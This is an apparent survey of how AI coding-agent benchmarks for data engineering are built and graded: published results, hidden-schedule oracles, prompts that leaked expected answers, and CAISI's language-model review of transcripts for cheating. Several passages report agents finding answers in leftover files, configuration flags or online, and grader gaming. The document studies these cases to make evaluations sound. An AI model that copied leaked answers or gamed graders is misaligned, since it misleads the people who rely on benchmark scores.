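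To avoid such false failures, the task text has to state every rule that the assertions enforce, which makes it long. ZenML's *Building Agent-First Data Infrastructure with Comprehensive Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) summarizes a talk by Bauplan, a Snowflake competitor, about a Snowflake benchmark of 100 dbt tasks, presumably this one. Bauplan put the average instruction at 120 lines and 6,000 tokens, and argued that writing the SQL by hand would be quicker. ZenML answers that large companies may need that much precision. Either way, a high score on such tasks mostly shows that an agent can carry out a detailed specification. Using ADE-bench, Stancil found that agents could solve very hard problems when given plenty of direction but sometimes struggled with simple ones when the request was vague.

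### The published results

Snowflake ran three language models, each in at least two agent programs. An agent program gives a model its tools and manages its work. Snowflake calls these programs "harnesses", but they are separate from the evaluation harness, which does the grading. CoCo is Snowflake's agent program, Claude Code is Anthropic's and Codex is OpenAI's. Each combination of model and agent program attempted every task three times. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that passed, and Pass^3 is the share of tasks for which all three attempts passed.

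| Agent program | Language model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo | Opus 5 | 73.8% | 64.1% | $0.76 |
| Claude Code | Opus 5 | 69.6% | 60.2% | $2.96 |
| CoCo | GPT 5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 55.3% | $0.36 |
| Codex | GPT 5.6 Sol | 60.5% | 49.5% | $0.54 |
| CoCo | Sonnet 5 | 56.6% | 40.8% | $0.66 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 5 | 56.6% | 40.8% | $1.53 |

The best combination passed 228 of its 309 attempts and solved 66 of the 103 tasks (64.1%) on all three attempts. If every task had the same 73.8% chance of passing on each attempt, only about 40% would have passed all three, so the failures cluster in particular tasks.

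The two rates also give a rough count of those tasks. The 66 reliable tasks account for 198 passes, which leaves 30 passes among the other 37 tasks. Each of those 37 passed at most twice, so between 15 and 30 of them passed at least once, and the best combination never solved the remaining 7 to 22. These tasks may just be hard, but an auditor looking for faulty assertions should start with them.

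Snowflake sells CoCo, the agent program at the top of its own table. With Opus 5, CoCo leads Claude Code by 13 attempts out of 309, and Snowflake gives no margin of error. With Sonnet 5 the two are level. The difference in cost is much larger, which Snowflake attributes mainly to CoCo running fewer queries and taking fewer steps. Claude Code also tested its work on DuckDB more often, which Snowflake considers unnecessary because the task specified Snowflake as the database. By Snowflake's own account, though, this measures how well an agent ignores irrelevant details in instructions that Snowflake helped write.

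The choice of database may also favor CoCo, since Snowflake designed it to work with its own platform. Outsiders can check this because the same 103 tasks also run on DuckDB, without a Snowflake account. Snowflake Labs recommends running both versions, since a task that passes on DuckDB but fails on Snowflake points to a problem with the platform rather than with the agent's understanding of the data. Repeating the comparison in the table above on DuckDB would show how much of its lead CoCo keeps there.

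Vendors have used ADE-bench in the same way. In June, Snowflake (2026) advertised CoCo with a pass rate of 72.1% from internal testing, against 65.1% for both Claude Code and Codex. Those percentages match 31 and 28 tasks out of 43, the number of tasks in Mitra's run, so the lead may be three tasks. dbt Labs also has a commercial interest. *Introducing ADE-bench* (Chubb, 2026) reported higher pass rates when agents used Fusion, the company's newer dbt engine.

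Scores on ADE-bench are also hard to compare because the benchmark keeps changing size. Mitra counted 43 tasks in April, the benchmark distribution site Harbor Hub lists 48, and Snowflake's announcement gives 63.

### How blind the benchmark is

An agent working on a data-eng-bench task has no copy of the assertions or the reference solution. Snowflake Labs published all 103 tasks in the repository, so anyone else can look at them. The benchmark is therefore blind only during a run, and only if the agent cannot reach the published files.

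The ready-made settings for Claude Code turn off its tools for searching the web and opening web pages. People who test other agents have to turn off the equivalent tools themselves. An agent with a command line may still be able to reach the network through other programs in the container. Snowflake Labs offers a much stricter, optional safeguard, which is to run the task with Harbor's allowlist so that the container can contact only listed addresses. The DuckDB version needs only the address of the language model's provider, and the Snowflake version also needs the address of the warehouse.

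As another safeguard, the public leaderboard's maintainers review the agents' transcripts before they add a score. Anyone who submits a result must run every task at least three times and upload the runs publicly. A reviewer could notice an agent opening the repository or typing finished figures into a model. But each submission has at least 309 transcripts to read, and the review doesn't cover scores that a company publishes on its own website.

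Transcripts don't reliably show when a language model is remembering a solution from its training data. The public uploads make this problem somewhat worse over time, because every successful run adds another working solution to the web. Scores from models trained before August 2026 are the least exposed to it.

ADE-bench has the same weakness, since its tasks and solution scripts are public too. It keeps the expected tables out of the container until the agent has stopped, but the command that dbt Labs documents for running Claude Code explicitly allows the agent to fetch web pages. An operator who wants a blind run has to change that setting. A later section covers agents that did look up answers.

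A company can avoid publication by testing on private work. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes SnowPR, a set of 65 tasks drawn from its engineers' changes to the company's own code. The hidden tests are the ones the engineers wrote for each change. Snowflake checks that these tests pass with the real change and fail without it, which supplies both a correct and an incorrect known-answer control. Each task must also pass 11 automatic checks and an adversarial review, in which the reviewer tries to make the grading go wrong. For the 19 repair tasks in data-eng-bench, the incorrect control would take almost no work, because the broken project that the agent receives should already fail.

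Snowflake reports that its own agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks in SnowPR, more than any other agent in the comparison, but because the benchmark is private, outsiders have no practical way to repeat the test. Stancil considers internal benchmarks harder to trust for this reason, especially when the company that runs them also sells an agent. A skeptical reader can at least download the data-eng-bench tasks, read the assertions and run the agents again.

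## ArrivalBench: grading pipelines as data keeps arriving

Suppose the shop receives two orders on day 1, for 100 and 50. On day 2, the order system sends the 50 order again, and a third order for 30 arrives late, although the customer placed it on day 1. The correct total for day 1 is 180. A pipeline that never revisits a finished day still reports 150, and one that adds up whatever arrives reports 230. At the end of day 1, both pipelines would have correctly reported 150, so an oracle that loaded the data only once would have passed them.

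*ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) tests whether pipelines written by agents can handle records that arrive late, twice or out of order. After the agent has finished, the harness runs its pipeline repeatedly on such records. These deliveries are common. For example, Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, has a documented mode in which it never loses a message but may send it more than once.

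Kothari first examined how nine existing benchmarks grade data work. Two require only a single query, which stores nothing between runs. The other seven, including ELT-Bench and ADE-bench, require something that stores data, but they run it only once for grading, on a fixed copy of the data called a *snapshot*. Snowflake's data-eng-bench, which is not among the nine, does check a second run.

### One log, many deliveries

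Each of ArrivalBench's 40 tasks has a log, which is a complete list of events such as orders. A *delivery schedule* splits this log into batches and may repeat, reorder or hold back some of the events. The harness runs the agent's script once per batch, on a database that keeps its contents between runs. After the last batch, the oracle checks whether

final_state(pipeline, schedule) = batch_recompute(complete log)

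A separate program computes the table on the right-hand side from the whole log at once, counting each event once. The shop's log contains orders of 100, 50 and 30, so the answer is 180 under every schedule. This program is independent of the task's reference pipeline, so a faulty reference pipeline cannot be checked against its own output.

The method combines recomputation with a metamorphic check, in which the delivery changes but the correct table stays the same. If a pipeline gets the table right from a single load but wrong from several batches, the agent probably understood the columns but mishandled the batches. Ambiguous column descriptions, which caused many of ELT-Bench's false failures, matter less here. A pipeline built on a misread description would already fail the single load, and the benchmark's main measure excludes pipelines that fail it.

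The oracle checks the table only after the last arrival. A pipeline that showed a wrong total for most of the run and corrected it in the final batch would pass, although a shop owner who reads the table every morning would have seen the wrong figures.

Kothari uses six kinds of disturbance, called hazards:

| Hazard | What it could look like in the shop | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Late arrival | The order for 30 arrives a day late | The pipeline leaves it out |
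| Out-of-order changes | A customer raises an order from 50 to 70, and the new amount arrives before the old one | The old amount overwrites the new one |
| Duplicate delivery | The order for 50 arrives twice | The pipeline counts it twice |
| Crash and retry | The script stops halfway through a batch, and the harness delivers the batch again | The pipeline counts the first half twice |
| Backfill | The harness sends day 1 again, including an order it had held back | The pipeline counts the old orders twice |
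| New column | A discount column appears only in later batches | The script crashes on an earlier batch |

Most tasks use four or five of these. Two further schedules contain no hazards. One delivers all the data in a single batch, and the other delivers several batches in order.

Before admitting a task, Kothari ran known-answer controls on it. The reference pipeline had to pass under every schedule. At least one deliberately broken pipeline per task, 42 in all, had to pass the snapshot test and then fail on the hazards it was built to fail. This check rejected five pipelines that were meant to be broken but still gave correct answers. For example, if a task asks for each day's largest order, duplicating an order of 50 doesn't change the answer when the largest order is 100.

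### What the agent knows

The agent in ArrivalBench receives a prompt and returns one DuckDB script. It has no command line and no files to search, so it cannot come across the schedules or the oracle's code while working.

The prompt contains the task description, the columns of the source and target tables, and the existing pipeline if the task is to change or repair one. It also contains an "execution contract", under which the script runs once per batch, sees only the records in that batch, and must save any history it will need later. Each record has an event number, the time of the event, and its position in the order of arrival. The contract doesn't mention late or repeated records.

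The prompt then describes the snapshot test, in which the harness loads the complete log as a single batch, runs the script once and compares the result with the expected table. The agent has up to three attempts at this test. After a failed attempt, the harness returns either the database's error message or a summary of the differences, with up to three example rows. The agent gets no feedback about the schedules, and the oracle grades only its final script.

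To guard against leakage, Kothari scans the prompts and the feedback for words that would reveal a hazard. The scan can't catch hints that use different words, and the contract does contain some clues. It distinguishes the time of an event from the order of arrival, and it tells the agent that the script will run many times.

The feedback may also reveal a little of the expected answer. Every schedule delivers the same records, so the expected table is the same in the snapshot test and after every schedule. The agent can receive feedback at most twice before its last attempt, so it can see at most six example rows. These are unlikely to help much unless the table is very small, and the main secret in ArrivalBench is how the data will arrive rather than the table it should produce.

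### Results on the first load and afterwards

Kothari tested 11 models from eight organizations. Each model wrote five pipelines per task, for 2,200 in total. The *silent failure rate* in the table below is the share of pipelines that produced a wrong table under at least one hazard, among those that passed the snapshot test and did not crash under any of the task's hazards. The last column comes from a second run, in which every model wrote a new set of pipelines.

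| Model | Passed first load | Silent failure rate (95% interval) | Silent failure rate, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 7.0% (1.5–14.5) | 8.5% |
| Opus 5 | 100.0% | 16.7% (8.5–26.4) | 21.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% (22.7–48.8) | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 45.3% (31.9–59.0) | 47.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 48.2% (32.8–63.6) | 44.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 99.5% | 50.2% (38.0–62.6) | 49.3% |
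| Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 52.2% (37.4–66.9) | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 52.4% (38.6–66.2) | 52.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.5% | 54.7% (39.1–70.4) | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 99.2% | 73.7% (60.6–85.7) | 75.6% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% (67.2–89.9) | 79.1% |

Ten of the models score nearly the same on the snapshot test, but their silent failure rates range from 7.0% to 73.7%. Regrading one model's 200 pipelines to detect silent failures took 230 seconds on a single processor core, so other benchmarks could add a similar test.

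The intervals are wide because they depend on the number of tasks, not the number of pipelines. Kothari calculated them by drawing 40 tasks at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, 10,000 times. Sampling by task is right because pipelines for the same task tend to fail together. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's 14 silent failures were all in the same five tasks. With so few tasks, the data don't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Opus 5, and the six models between 45% and 55% are effectively tied.

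The three attempts could encourage agents to patch their scripts just enough to pass the snapshot test. Repaired pipelines failed more often under the hazards, at 69.5% compared with 47.7% for those that passed at the first attempt (counting crashes as well as wrong tables), but they were mostly for harder tasks. When Kothari compared pipelines by the same model for the same task, the difference was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −6.6 to 6.6.

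The hazards explain only part of the weakest models' failures. When several batches arrived in order with no duplicates, Codestral still passed just 60.8% of the time, and Qwen3-Coder-Next passed 68.2%. Excluding pipelines that failed this easier test lowers Qwen3-Coder-Next's silent failure rate from 73.7% to 57.6% but does not change the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

All 11 models did better with late and out-of-order records than with duplicates, retries and backfills, by an average of 4.0 to 39.4 points depending on the model. In the shop example, agents were more likely to report 230 than 150. To avoid the 230, a pipeline has to be *idempotent*, meaning that processing the same record twice has the same effect as processing it once. Sonnet 5 passed at least 98.9% of the time on both ordering hazards, but only 51.8% on its worst repetition hazard.

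This pattern may partly reflect the benchmark's design. DuckDB makes it easy to sort records by time, and the models have no equally familiar method that they tend to use for replacing an existing row. All the reference pipelines also filter out known events with the same technique. Kothari regards a test on a second database as the most valuable next step.

### Wrong tables and crashes

The oracle returns different verdicts for a wrong table and a crash, which matters in practice because a crash usually triggers an alarm. *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran* (Arun, 2026) describes an advertising pipeline at InMarket that ran for 11 days without an error while its audience counts were 40% wrong. An ad network had renamed a field, so records no longer matched, and the team found out only when a client complained about a campaign. ArrivalBench's test of changing columns wouldn't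 reveal much about this kind of fault, because it appears in only two tasks, adds columns instead of renaming them, and produced crashes but no silent errors.

Kothari also tested four models with a one-paragraph warning added to the prompt. The warning listed five hazards and stated that the final table must equal a recomputation from the complete log. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is without the warning and the second is with it.

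| Model | Silent failure rate | Crashes or no usable script | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 7.0% → 0.0% |
| Opus 5 | 16.7% → 0.0% | 5.0% → 1.5% | 21.0% → 1.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 48.2% → 10.5% | 9.0% → 37.0% | 51.0% → 44.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% → 35.1% | 30.5% → 29.5% | 67.5% → 54.5% |

The silent failure rate excludes crashed pipelines, so the first two columns don't add up to the third. Where the table shows zero failures in 40 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 7.5% (3 ÷ 40, a standard approximation for the upper limit).

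Sonnet 5's results show why the separate verdicts are useful. The warning eliminated most of its wrong tables but reduced its total failures by only seven points. With the warning, Sonnet 5 usually declared the event number a primary key, a column in which the database allows no repeats. When the shop's order for 50 arrived again, such a database would reject it and the script would stop. A stopped pipeline with an alarm is arguably better than an unnoticed wrong total, but the shop has no current figures until someone repairs the pipeline.

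Another prompt prescribed a structure without mentioning hazards. The agent was to save each new event in a history table, unless its number was already there, and then compute the target table from that history. Adapted to the shop, the first step might look like this:

```sql
insert into order_history
select b.order_id, b.day, b.amount
from order_batch b
where not exists (
  select 1 from order_history h
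  where h.order_id = b.order_id);
```

This works if the second copy of the 50 arrives in a later batch. If both copies arrive in the same batch, neither is in the history when the database checks, so it saves both. In one of Sonnet 5's pipelines, this mistake turned sales of 425 into 675. With this prompt, Haiku 4.5's silent failure rate fell from 52.2% to zero, while Sonnet 5's was 54.4%, no better than without it. All of Sonnet 5's silent failures with the prompt involved duplicates. Kothari takes responsibility for these failures, because the instruction covered events already in the history but not duplicates that arrive together.

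### Checks on the harness

Kothari reports no outside or adversarial review of the harness. The paper describes all 11 models as "independently re-run", but this refers to the second set of pipelines, which the same harness graded. The repetition is good evidence that chance had little effect on the results, since no model's rate moved by more than 5.9 points. But it can't reveal a mistake in the oracle, because the same mistake would affect both runs.

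The defects found so far come from Kothari's own checks, with full access to the code and the stored results:

- The harness rejected scripts that began with a comment. This wrongly excluded four pipelines by MiniMax M3. Grading them raised that model's silent failure rate from 48.2% to 50.2%.
- A limit on output length cut off 14 attempts by two models before they had written any code. With twice the limit, 13 of them produced a pipeline. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate would rise from 45.3% to 46.5%, and MiniMax M3's would fall from 50.2% to 48.9%. The published results keep the original limit because the other models had to work within it.
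- The oracle crashed when a table had an empty value in its key column. This stopped the second run of Codestral after 18 tasks, but it did not produce any wrong verdicts.

None of these alters the overall picture. Kothari also regraded all 28,041 stored verdicts, including those from the runs with extra prompts, and every one came out the same. This shows that the oracle is consistent, though it could still be wrong. Working out the results for four pipelines by hand, including one known failure, was a better test of its correctness. But four is a very small sample, and the hand calculation did not cover what happens when a script crashes and restarts.

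One person was responsible for all the tasks, reference pipelines and broken pipelines. An AI assistant drafted 19 of the tasks, templates generated 11, and AI tools also helped build the harness. The known-answer controls test whether each task behaves as its author intended, but not whether the author's intention was right. Kothari leaves an audit like the one Zanoli and colleagues did on ELT-Bench to future work. Outsiders can't easily do one, because the current version of the paper doesn't include the code, tasks or oracle.

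### A requirement or an expectation

An agent that fails under a hidden schedule may have missed a requirement that the task didn't state. Kothari argues that handling late and repeated data is basic competence for an engineer, and that a typical request for a revenue table wouldn't mention it. On this view, stating the requirement would defeat the purpose of the test.

Other researchers set different limits on what a benchmark may hide. *Relic* (2026) proposes that it may hide its test inputs but not its requirements. If the task asks a program to read JSON files, the oracle may use a JSON file the agent has never seen, but it may not require the program to read another format. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark for server programs, uses a reviewing agent to reject hidden tests that the visible specification does not clearly support. Both rules would probably exclude ArrivalBench's duplicates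 when the prompt contains no warning.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) takes a less strict approach and looks for tests that demand more than the task does. It sorts requirements into those the task specifies, those that follow from convention or existing code, and those that remain open. For each open requirement, a language model has to describe a reasonable, correct solution that would violate it.

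Such a solution is hard to imagine for duplicates. Every record has an event number, and no shop wants to count the same order twice. Removing duplicates therefore seems a convention we could expect an agent to know.

Late records can reasonably be handled in more than one way. A shop might close its books at midnight and enter the late order under day 2, in which case 150 is the correct total for day 1. The documentation of Spark, a widely used data processing system, describes dropping records that arrive after a set limit. ArrivalBench counts dropping late records as a failure, and its schedules hold back 5% of eligible events until the last batch, so any such limit would lose data. Kothari chose this rule deliberately and acknowledges that a benchmark for systems with a time limit would have to accept dropping records that miss it, and state that rule in the task.

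This objection affects the results less than one might expect. Six of the 11 models, including the four with the lowest silent failure rates, passed at least 96% of the time on both ordering hazards. Their silent failures came mostly from counting records twice, which is much harder to defend.

A stronger objection is that the prompt tells the agent that the harness will load all the data at once and run the script once, although the contract describes many runs. Kothari lists this as a limitation because a model could assume that the pipeline will be used the way it is tested. An agent might also recognize the need to handle duplicates and choose not to. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, notes that agents may skip unstated requirements because test-based rewards give no credit for untested behavior.

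Four practicing data engineers also wrote 19 pipelines for five of the tasks, using the prompt without the warning. Of their usable pipelines, 57.1% failed silently, compared with 0% to 68% for the models on the same tasks. Kothari had predicted 5% to 15%. The engineers were unpaid and couldn't repair their scripts after a failed test, and the sample is far too small to show what engineers in general would do. But the results don't support the expectation that professionals handle these cases without being asked.

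The version with the warning is fairer as a test of ability, because it states the requirement and hides only the schedules. But it also lists the hazards, so the agent no longer has to think of them. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) studies the same trade-off in coding benchmarks, where extra detail can spare an agent from guessing or give away part of the solution. A compromise, which Kothari did not test, would be to state only that the final table must match the complete log, however the records arrive.

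A company that plans to give agents short requests should use the results without the warning, since they show what an agent does by default. The results with the warning are better for comparing what models can do when they know the requirement, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 have almost no failures in that setting, which leaves little to compare between them.

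## A datasheet benchmark whose prompts gave away the answers

ArrivalBench scanned its prompts for words that would hint at the hidden tests. The prompts in another 2026 benchmark contained the expected answers, and nobody noticed until late in development.

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tested whether agents can find values in datasheets, the documents in which manufacturers specify electronic components. Both work at the chipmaker Infineon, which runs an internal service for this task. Their main set has 25 claims about a barometer, a light sensor and a current sensor. A typical claim is a component's maximum supply current under stated conditions. The agent uses tools to open the datasheet, search its text and extract tables, then submits a value with a quotation and a confidence between 0 and 1. The oracle passes the answer if it contains certain required strings, usually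 a number and a unit, and the confidence reaches a set minimum.

### Two channels into the prompt

One record per claim held both what the agent should look up and how the oracle would grade it. To build the prompt, the harness serialised this record, which means that it converted every field to text, and put the result in the agent's message. An invented record for a fictional sensor shows the problem:

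```json
{
  "part": "TX9 temperature sensor",
  "parameter": "maximum supply current",
  "condition": "supply voltage 3.3 V",
  "description": "The part draws at most six milliamps.",
  "source_page": 4,
  "source_text": "Supply current, max: 6.0 mA",
  "required": ["6.0", "mA"],
  "claimed_value": 6.0,
  "tolerance": 0.05
}
```

The agent needs only the first three fields. The last five reveal where the answer is, what it is, which strings the oracle checks for and how large an error it allows. An agent could copy "6.0 mA" and a supporting quotation from the prompt without opening the datasheet.

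The description field also leaked answers. The agent was supposed to read it, but the people who prepared the claims had paraphrased answers in it, much like the "six milliamps" above. The descriptions revealed the number for most claims and the source page for several. Removing the grading fields from the prompt would therefore have stopped only the first leak. File permissions would have stopped neither, because the agent didn't have to open any forbidden file to see the answers.

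In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo and Chethan (2026) describe a similar leak in a test of how agents recover when a program rejects their request. The harness copied notes meant for the experimenter into every prompt. One note gave the correction the agent had to find, which was to replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream. Canedo and Chethan consider any benchmark at risk if the same person writes the task notes and the grader, because the notes tend to describe what the grader accepts.

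It is hard to tell how common such leaks are. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmark configurations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*. They confirmed leaks through prompts, examples or other parts of the harness in four of them. But the two researchers who judged the evidence had given the same verdict on incidents for only four of the nine before they discussed their disagreements.

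### What the repair changed

Ye and Lin repaired the prompts on 18 May 2026 and re-ran the full set of tests that day, then again on 20 May after correcting how the harness sent requests to the models. The agent results they finally published date from 21 and 22 May for the open-weights model Qwen3.6-27B, and from 5 June for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. By June, they had also locked a set of tools for physical measurements until the agent submitted its value, so that it couldn't use a measurement in place of the datasheet.

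These runs replaced all the earlier scores. The only older results still in the paper are counts of tool calls from two development versions.

Ye and Lin give no scores from before the repair, so readers can't calculate how much the leak raised them. After the repair, Claude and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 claims in each of three runs, so the repair cannot have lowered their scores. Qwen passed 23, 19 and 15, but 17 of its 18 failures were technical errors, such as ending a run without submitting an answer. With its reasoning mode off, it passed 25, 24 and 24. The claims were apparently easy enough for all three models to pass nearly all of them without the leak.

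The leak may still explain the paper's most striking example, in which an older Qwen model passed without calling a single tool. Ye and Lin trace the missing calls to a setting that forced the model to write in the answer format from the first token, so it could never start a call. That explains why the model didn't read the datasheet, but not how it got the values right. Ye and Lin don't connect the two faults, but they measured the missing calls before the repair, so the model may well have copied the values from the prompt. Memory is a less likely explanation, because when they later tested the model's successor without any datasheet, it answered five claims and got none right. However, Ye and Lin describe the older model's quotations as fabricated, which doesn't fit with copying, since the leaking prompt would have supplied real ones.

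Other agents evidently did read the datasheets. Three of the five expected answers for the current sensor were wrong, and Ye and Lin found the errors because the models gave different answers. One expected answer was 7.5 mA, but the datasheet gives 6 mA. Judging by the dates in the paper, the models gave these answers while the prompts still contained the wrong values.

The leak in Canedo and Chethan's benchmark had a clearer effect, because it hid the difference the experiment was meant to measure. At first, agents that received plain-English error messages did about as well as agents that received structured corrections. But the prompts contained answers, and some of the plain messages contained the literal fix. After Canedo and Chethan removed the answers from both, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 60.0% of attempts with plain messages and 96.7% with structured corrections.

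A benchmark's author can also measure a leak's effect directly. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), agents opened leftover backup files in 383 of 4,800 runs. The researchers repeated the affected groups of runs, though they found no detectable effect on scores when they compared runs within the same problems (p = 0.31). A similar comparison would have shown how much Ye and Lin's leak mattered.

### Deriving the expected answers again

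Rerunning a benchmark after repairing a leak doesn't undo decisions that researchers made before the repair. Ye and Lin had set the required strings and minimum confidences between 5 and 12 May, when the prompts still leaked answers. If they had chosen a minimum because leaky runs passed it, they would still have used it to grade the new runs.

To check this, a second annotator derived both again from the datasheets, the claim texts and a description of the procedure. The annotator had not seen the original strings, the minimums or any runs. The numbers compared as follows:

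| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Same number, ignoring differences in notation | 21 |
| Same quantity in another unit (100 Pa for 1 hPa) | 1 |
| Different number (125 for 160) | 1 |
| No answer | 2 |

The numbers matched exactly as written on only 15 claims. Most of the differences were in notation, such as "min 1.7" for "1.7". The one real disagreement was the annotator's mistake. The datasheet gives 160, but the annotator recorded 125, which belongs to a different claim.

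One of the two missing answers exposed a fault in the benchmark. The claim listed a supply of 3.0 V, but the datasheet specifies the value at 1.8 V. Ye and Lin had mixed the conditions of their physical test with those in the datasheet. The annotator overlooked the other answer, which is on the datasheet's first page.

The check of the minimum confidences failed because the instructions were ambiguous. Ye and Lin wanted the annotator to say how confident an agent must be for its answer to pass. The annotator instead recorded their own confidence in the value they had derived, and wrote 1.0 for 19 of the 23 claims they answered. Nearly every agent would have failed if these figures had been used as passing thresholds, so Ye and Lin reported this half of the check as lost.

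They looked at the agents' stored answers instead. The original minimum confidence was 0.7 for 22 claims and 0.6 for three. The agents' confidence exceeded the minimum by a median of 0.27, and the minimum decided the verdict in only one of 74 cases. Even if leaky runs had influenced these minimums, the effect on the published scores would be tiny.

The annotator's instructions also leaked an answer. They used "1.7" as a formatting example, and "1.7" was a required string for one of the claims. The example probably had little influence, because the annotator wrote "min 1.7" for that claim, which was the form the instructions warned against. An earlier draft of the instructions had given away four answers.

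The high agreement is good evidence that the required strings come from the datasheets rather than from leaky runs. It doesn't show that the 25 claims were a fair selection, because the annotator worked from the existing list. Ye and Lin acknowledge that they chose these claims during the leak and have no independent check on the choice.

### Keeping hidden fields out of the prompt

To fix the leaks, Ye and Lin replaced the serialised record with an *allowlist*, a list of the only fields that may enter a prompt. The benchmark's two prompt builders now use the same function to select fields, and twelve automated tests check the new behavior. Ye and Lin also rewrote the descriptions that leaked answers and restated one claim whose operating condition happened to equal its answer.

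An allowlist is safer than a list of forbidden fields because it keeps any new field out of the prompt until someone adds that field to the list. If someone created a field called `second_source_text`, a list of forbidden fields would let it into the prompt by default.

Ye and Lin do not propose separate data types for public and hidden fields, but these would add protection:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

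@dataclass
class PublicTask:
    part: str
    parameter: str
    condition: str
    description: str

@dataclass
class HiddenGrading:
    source_page: int
    source_text: str
    required: list[str]
    claimed_value: float
    tolerance: float

def build_prompt(task: PublicTask) -> str:
    return (f"Find the {task.parameter} of the {task.part}.\n"
            f"Condition: {task.condition}\n"
            f"Note: {task.description}")
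```

`build_prompt` receives no grading fields, so even a programmer who serialises the whole `PublicTask` cannot expose them. Python doesn't enforce these type labels when a program runs, but a separate type checker can report a mismatch before then. The author could go further and load the hidden type only in the grading process. SplitBench, which a later section describes, builds this separation into the framework.

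### Searching prompts for expected values

Separate types don't help if the description itself contains the answer. Canedo and Chethan's remedy is a script that searches every task field visible to the model for known answers, taken from the grader's code, and for paraphrases from a handmade list. The script reports an error if it finds a match, and they recommend running it automatically before each evaluation.

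Ye and Lin do not describe a search of this kind. A simple version, which goes slightly beyond Canedo and Chethan's by checking the finished prompt, might be:

```python
def find_leaks(prompt, expected_values):
    text = prompt.lower()
    return [v for v in expected_values if v.lower() in text]
```

If the prompt contains the whole invented record, a search for "6.0 mA" finds it in `source_text`. If the prompt contains only the public fields, the result depends on the description:

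| Description | Search for "6.0 mA" | Reveals the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "The maximum is 6.0 mA." | Match | Yes |
| "The part draws at most six milliamps." | No match | Yes |
| "The limit is 6000 µA." | No match | Yes |
| "The limit is twice the typical 3 mA." | No match | Yes |
| "Current drawn in continuous operation." | No match | No |

The search compares only characters. An author can add "six milliamps" and "6000 µA" to the list, but will probably miss other wordings. Searching for a bare "6" would catch one more of these descriptions, but would also flag any part number or voltage containing a 6. Ye and Lin's oracle had a similar weakness, since a required "1" also matches inside "1.7". When they paired claims with answers to other claims, between 2% and 3% of the wrong pairs passed.

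A benchmark can leak an answer without stating it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly neutral evidence files contained explanatory notes. One note stated that a table left out two requested models, so the agent could tell that the request had not been fully met. Simple baseline agents reached the maximum score, although the score predicted in the benchmark's specification was below 0.6.

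Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether models could name the files that a repair had changed. They ran an exact search on 199 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and found that 63 (31.7%) already contained the path or name of such a file. They call this a lower bound because the search misses paraphrases. It doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the benchmark, since people who report bugs often name files, and 28.6% of comparable reports from outside the benchmark also named one.

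Removing such tasks can also narrow the range of reports a study covers. Yang and colleagues compared reports in pairs, one from the benchmark and one from outside, and dropped a pair if either report named a file. This removed 98 of the 199 pairs. The remaining benchmark reports averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed, so the results apply mainly to short reports.

An author can check a prompt for paraphrased answers by giving it to a model without the datasheet and seeing whether the model still answers correctly. Ye and Lin ran this test to measure what the models remembered, but the results are also evidence that their repair worked. Without a datasheet, Claude got seven of the 25 claims right, six about the barometer, which is widely documented, and one about the light sensor. It got none of the five claims about the current sensor, a component Ye and Lin had included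 because the training data probably contained little about it. If the descriptions had still contained the answers, Claude should have got some of these right too. A correct answer about a well-known component could come from either a leak or memory, so an author who uses the test to look for leaks should include some obscure or invented components.

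## Agents that found the answer in files or online

An agent with a command line can find an answer that isn't in its prompt. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw this happen in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. To solve a challenge, the agent has to find a secret string, called a flag, by attacking a vulnerable program or examining a set of files. Someone had accidentally left a flag in a task's configuration file, and agents found it there.

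CAISI gives no count for that leak, but in late 2025 it published figures for three benchmarks after searching its older logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote the overview, define cheating as solving a task through a gap between what the task should measure and how it works in practice, so that the score is no longer valid. This includes *solution contamination*, where the agent gets information that gives away the solution, and *grader gaming*, where its submission scores well without doing what the task intended. The definition applies whether or not the model knew it was doing anything wrong. CAISI's *Background* explains that only the evaluator's intent matters, because the score is misleading either way.

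### How CAISI searched its transcripts

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used language models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The list included examples of what to flag and what not to flag. The reviewer returned the type of cheating, a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers.

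Three different models acted as reviewers, and CAISI counted a case if their average confidence was at least 5. Scores of 8, 6 and 1 would count, even though one reviewer saw almost no sign of cheating. People then checked every case of successful cheating before CAISI published the figures.

These reviewers judge how the agent got its answer, not whether the answer is right, so showing them the intended solution does not contradict the advice in *Blind Oracle* to hide a draft from a grader until the grader has derived its own answer. Without it, the reviewers often mistook honest work for cheating, particularly in hacking challenges, where authors hide flags in many different ways. Reviewers who see the intended solution may instead suspect a legitimate one because it is different. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that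 flag too much and having people narrow the rules.

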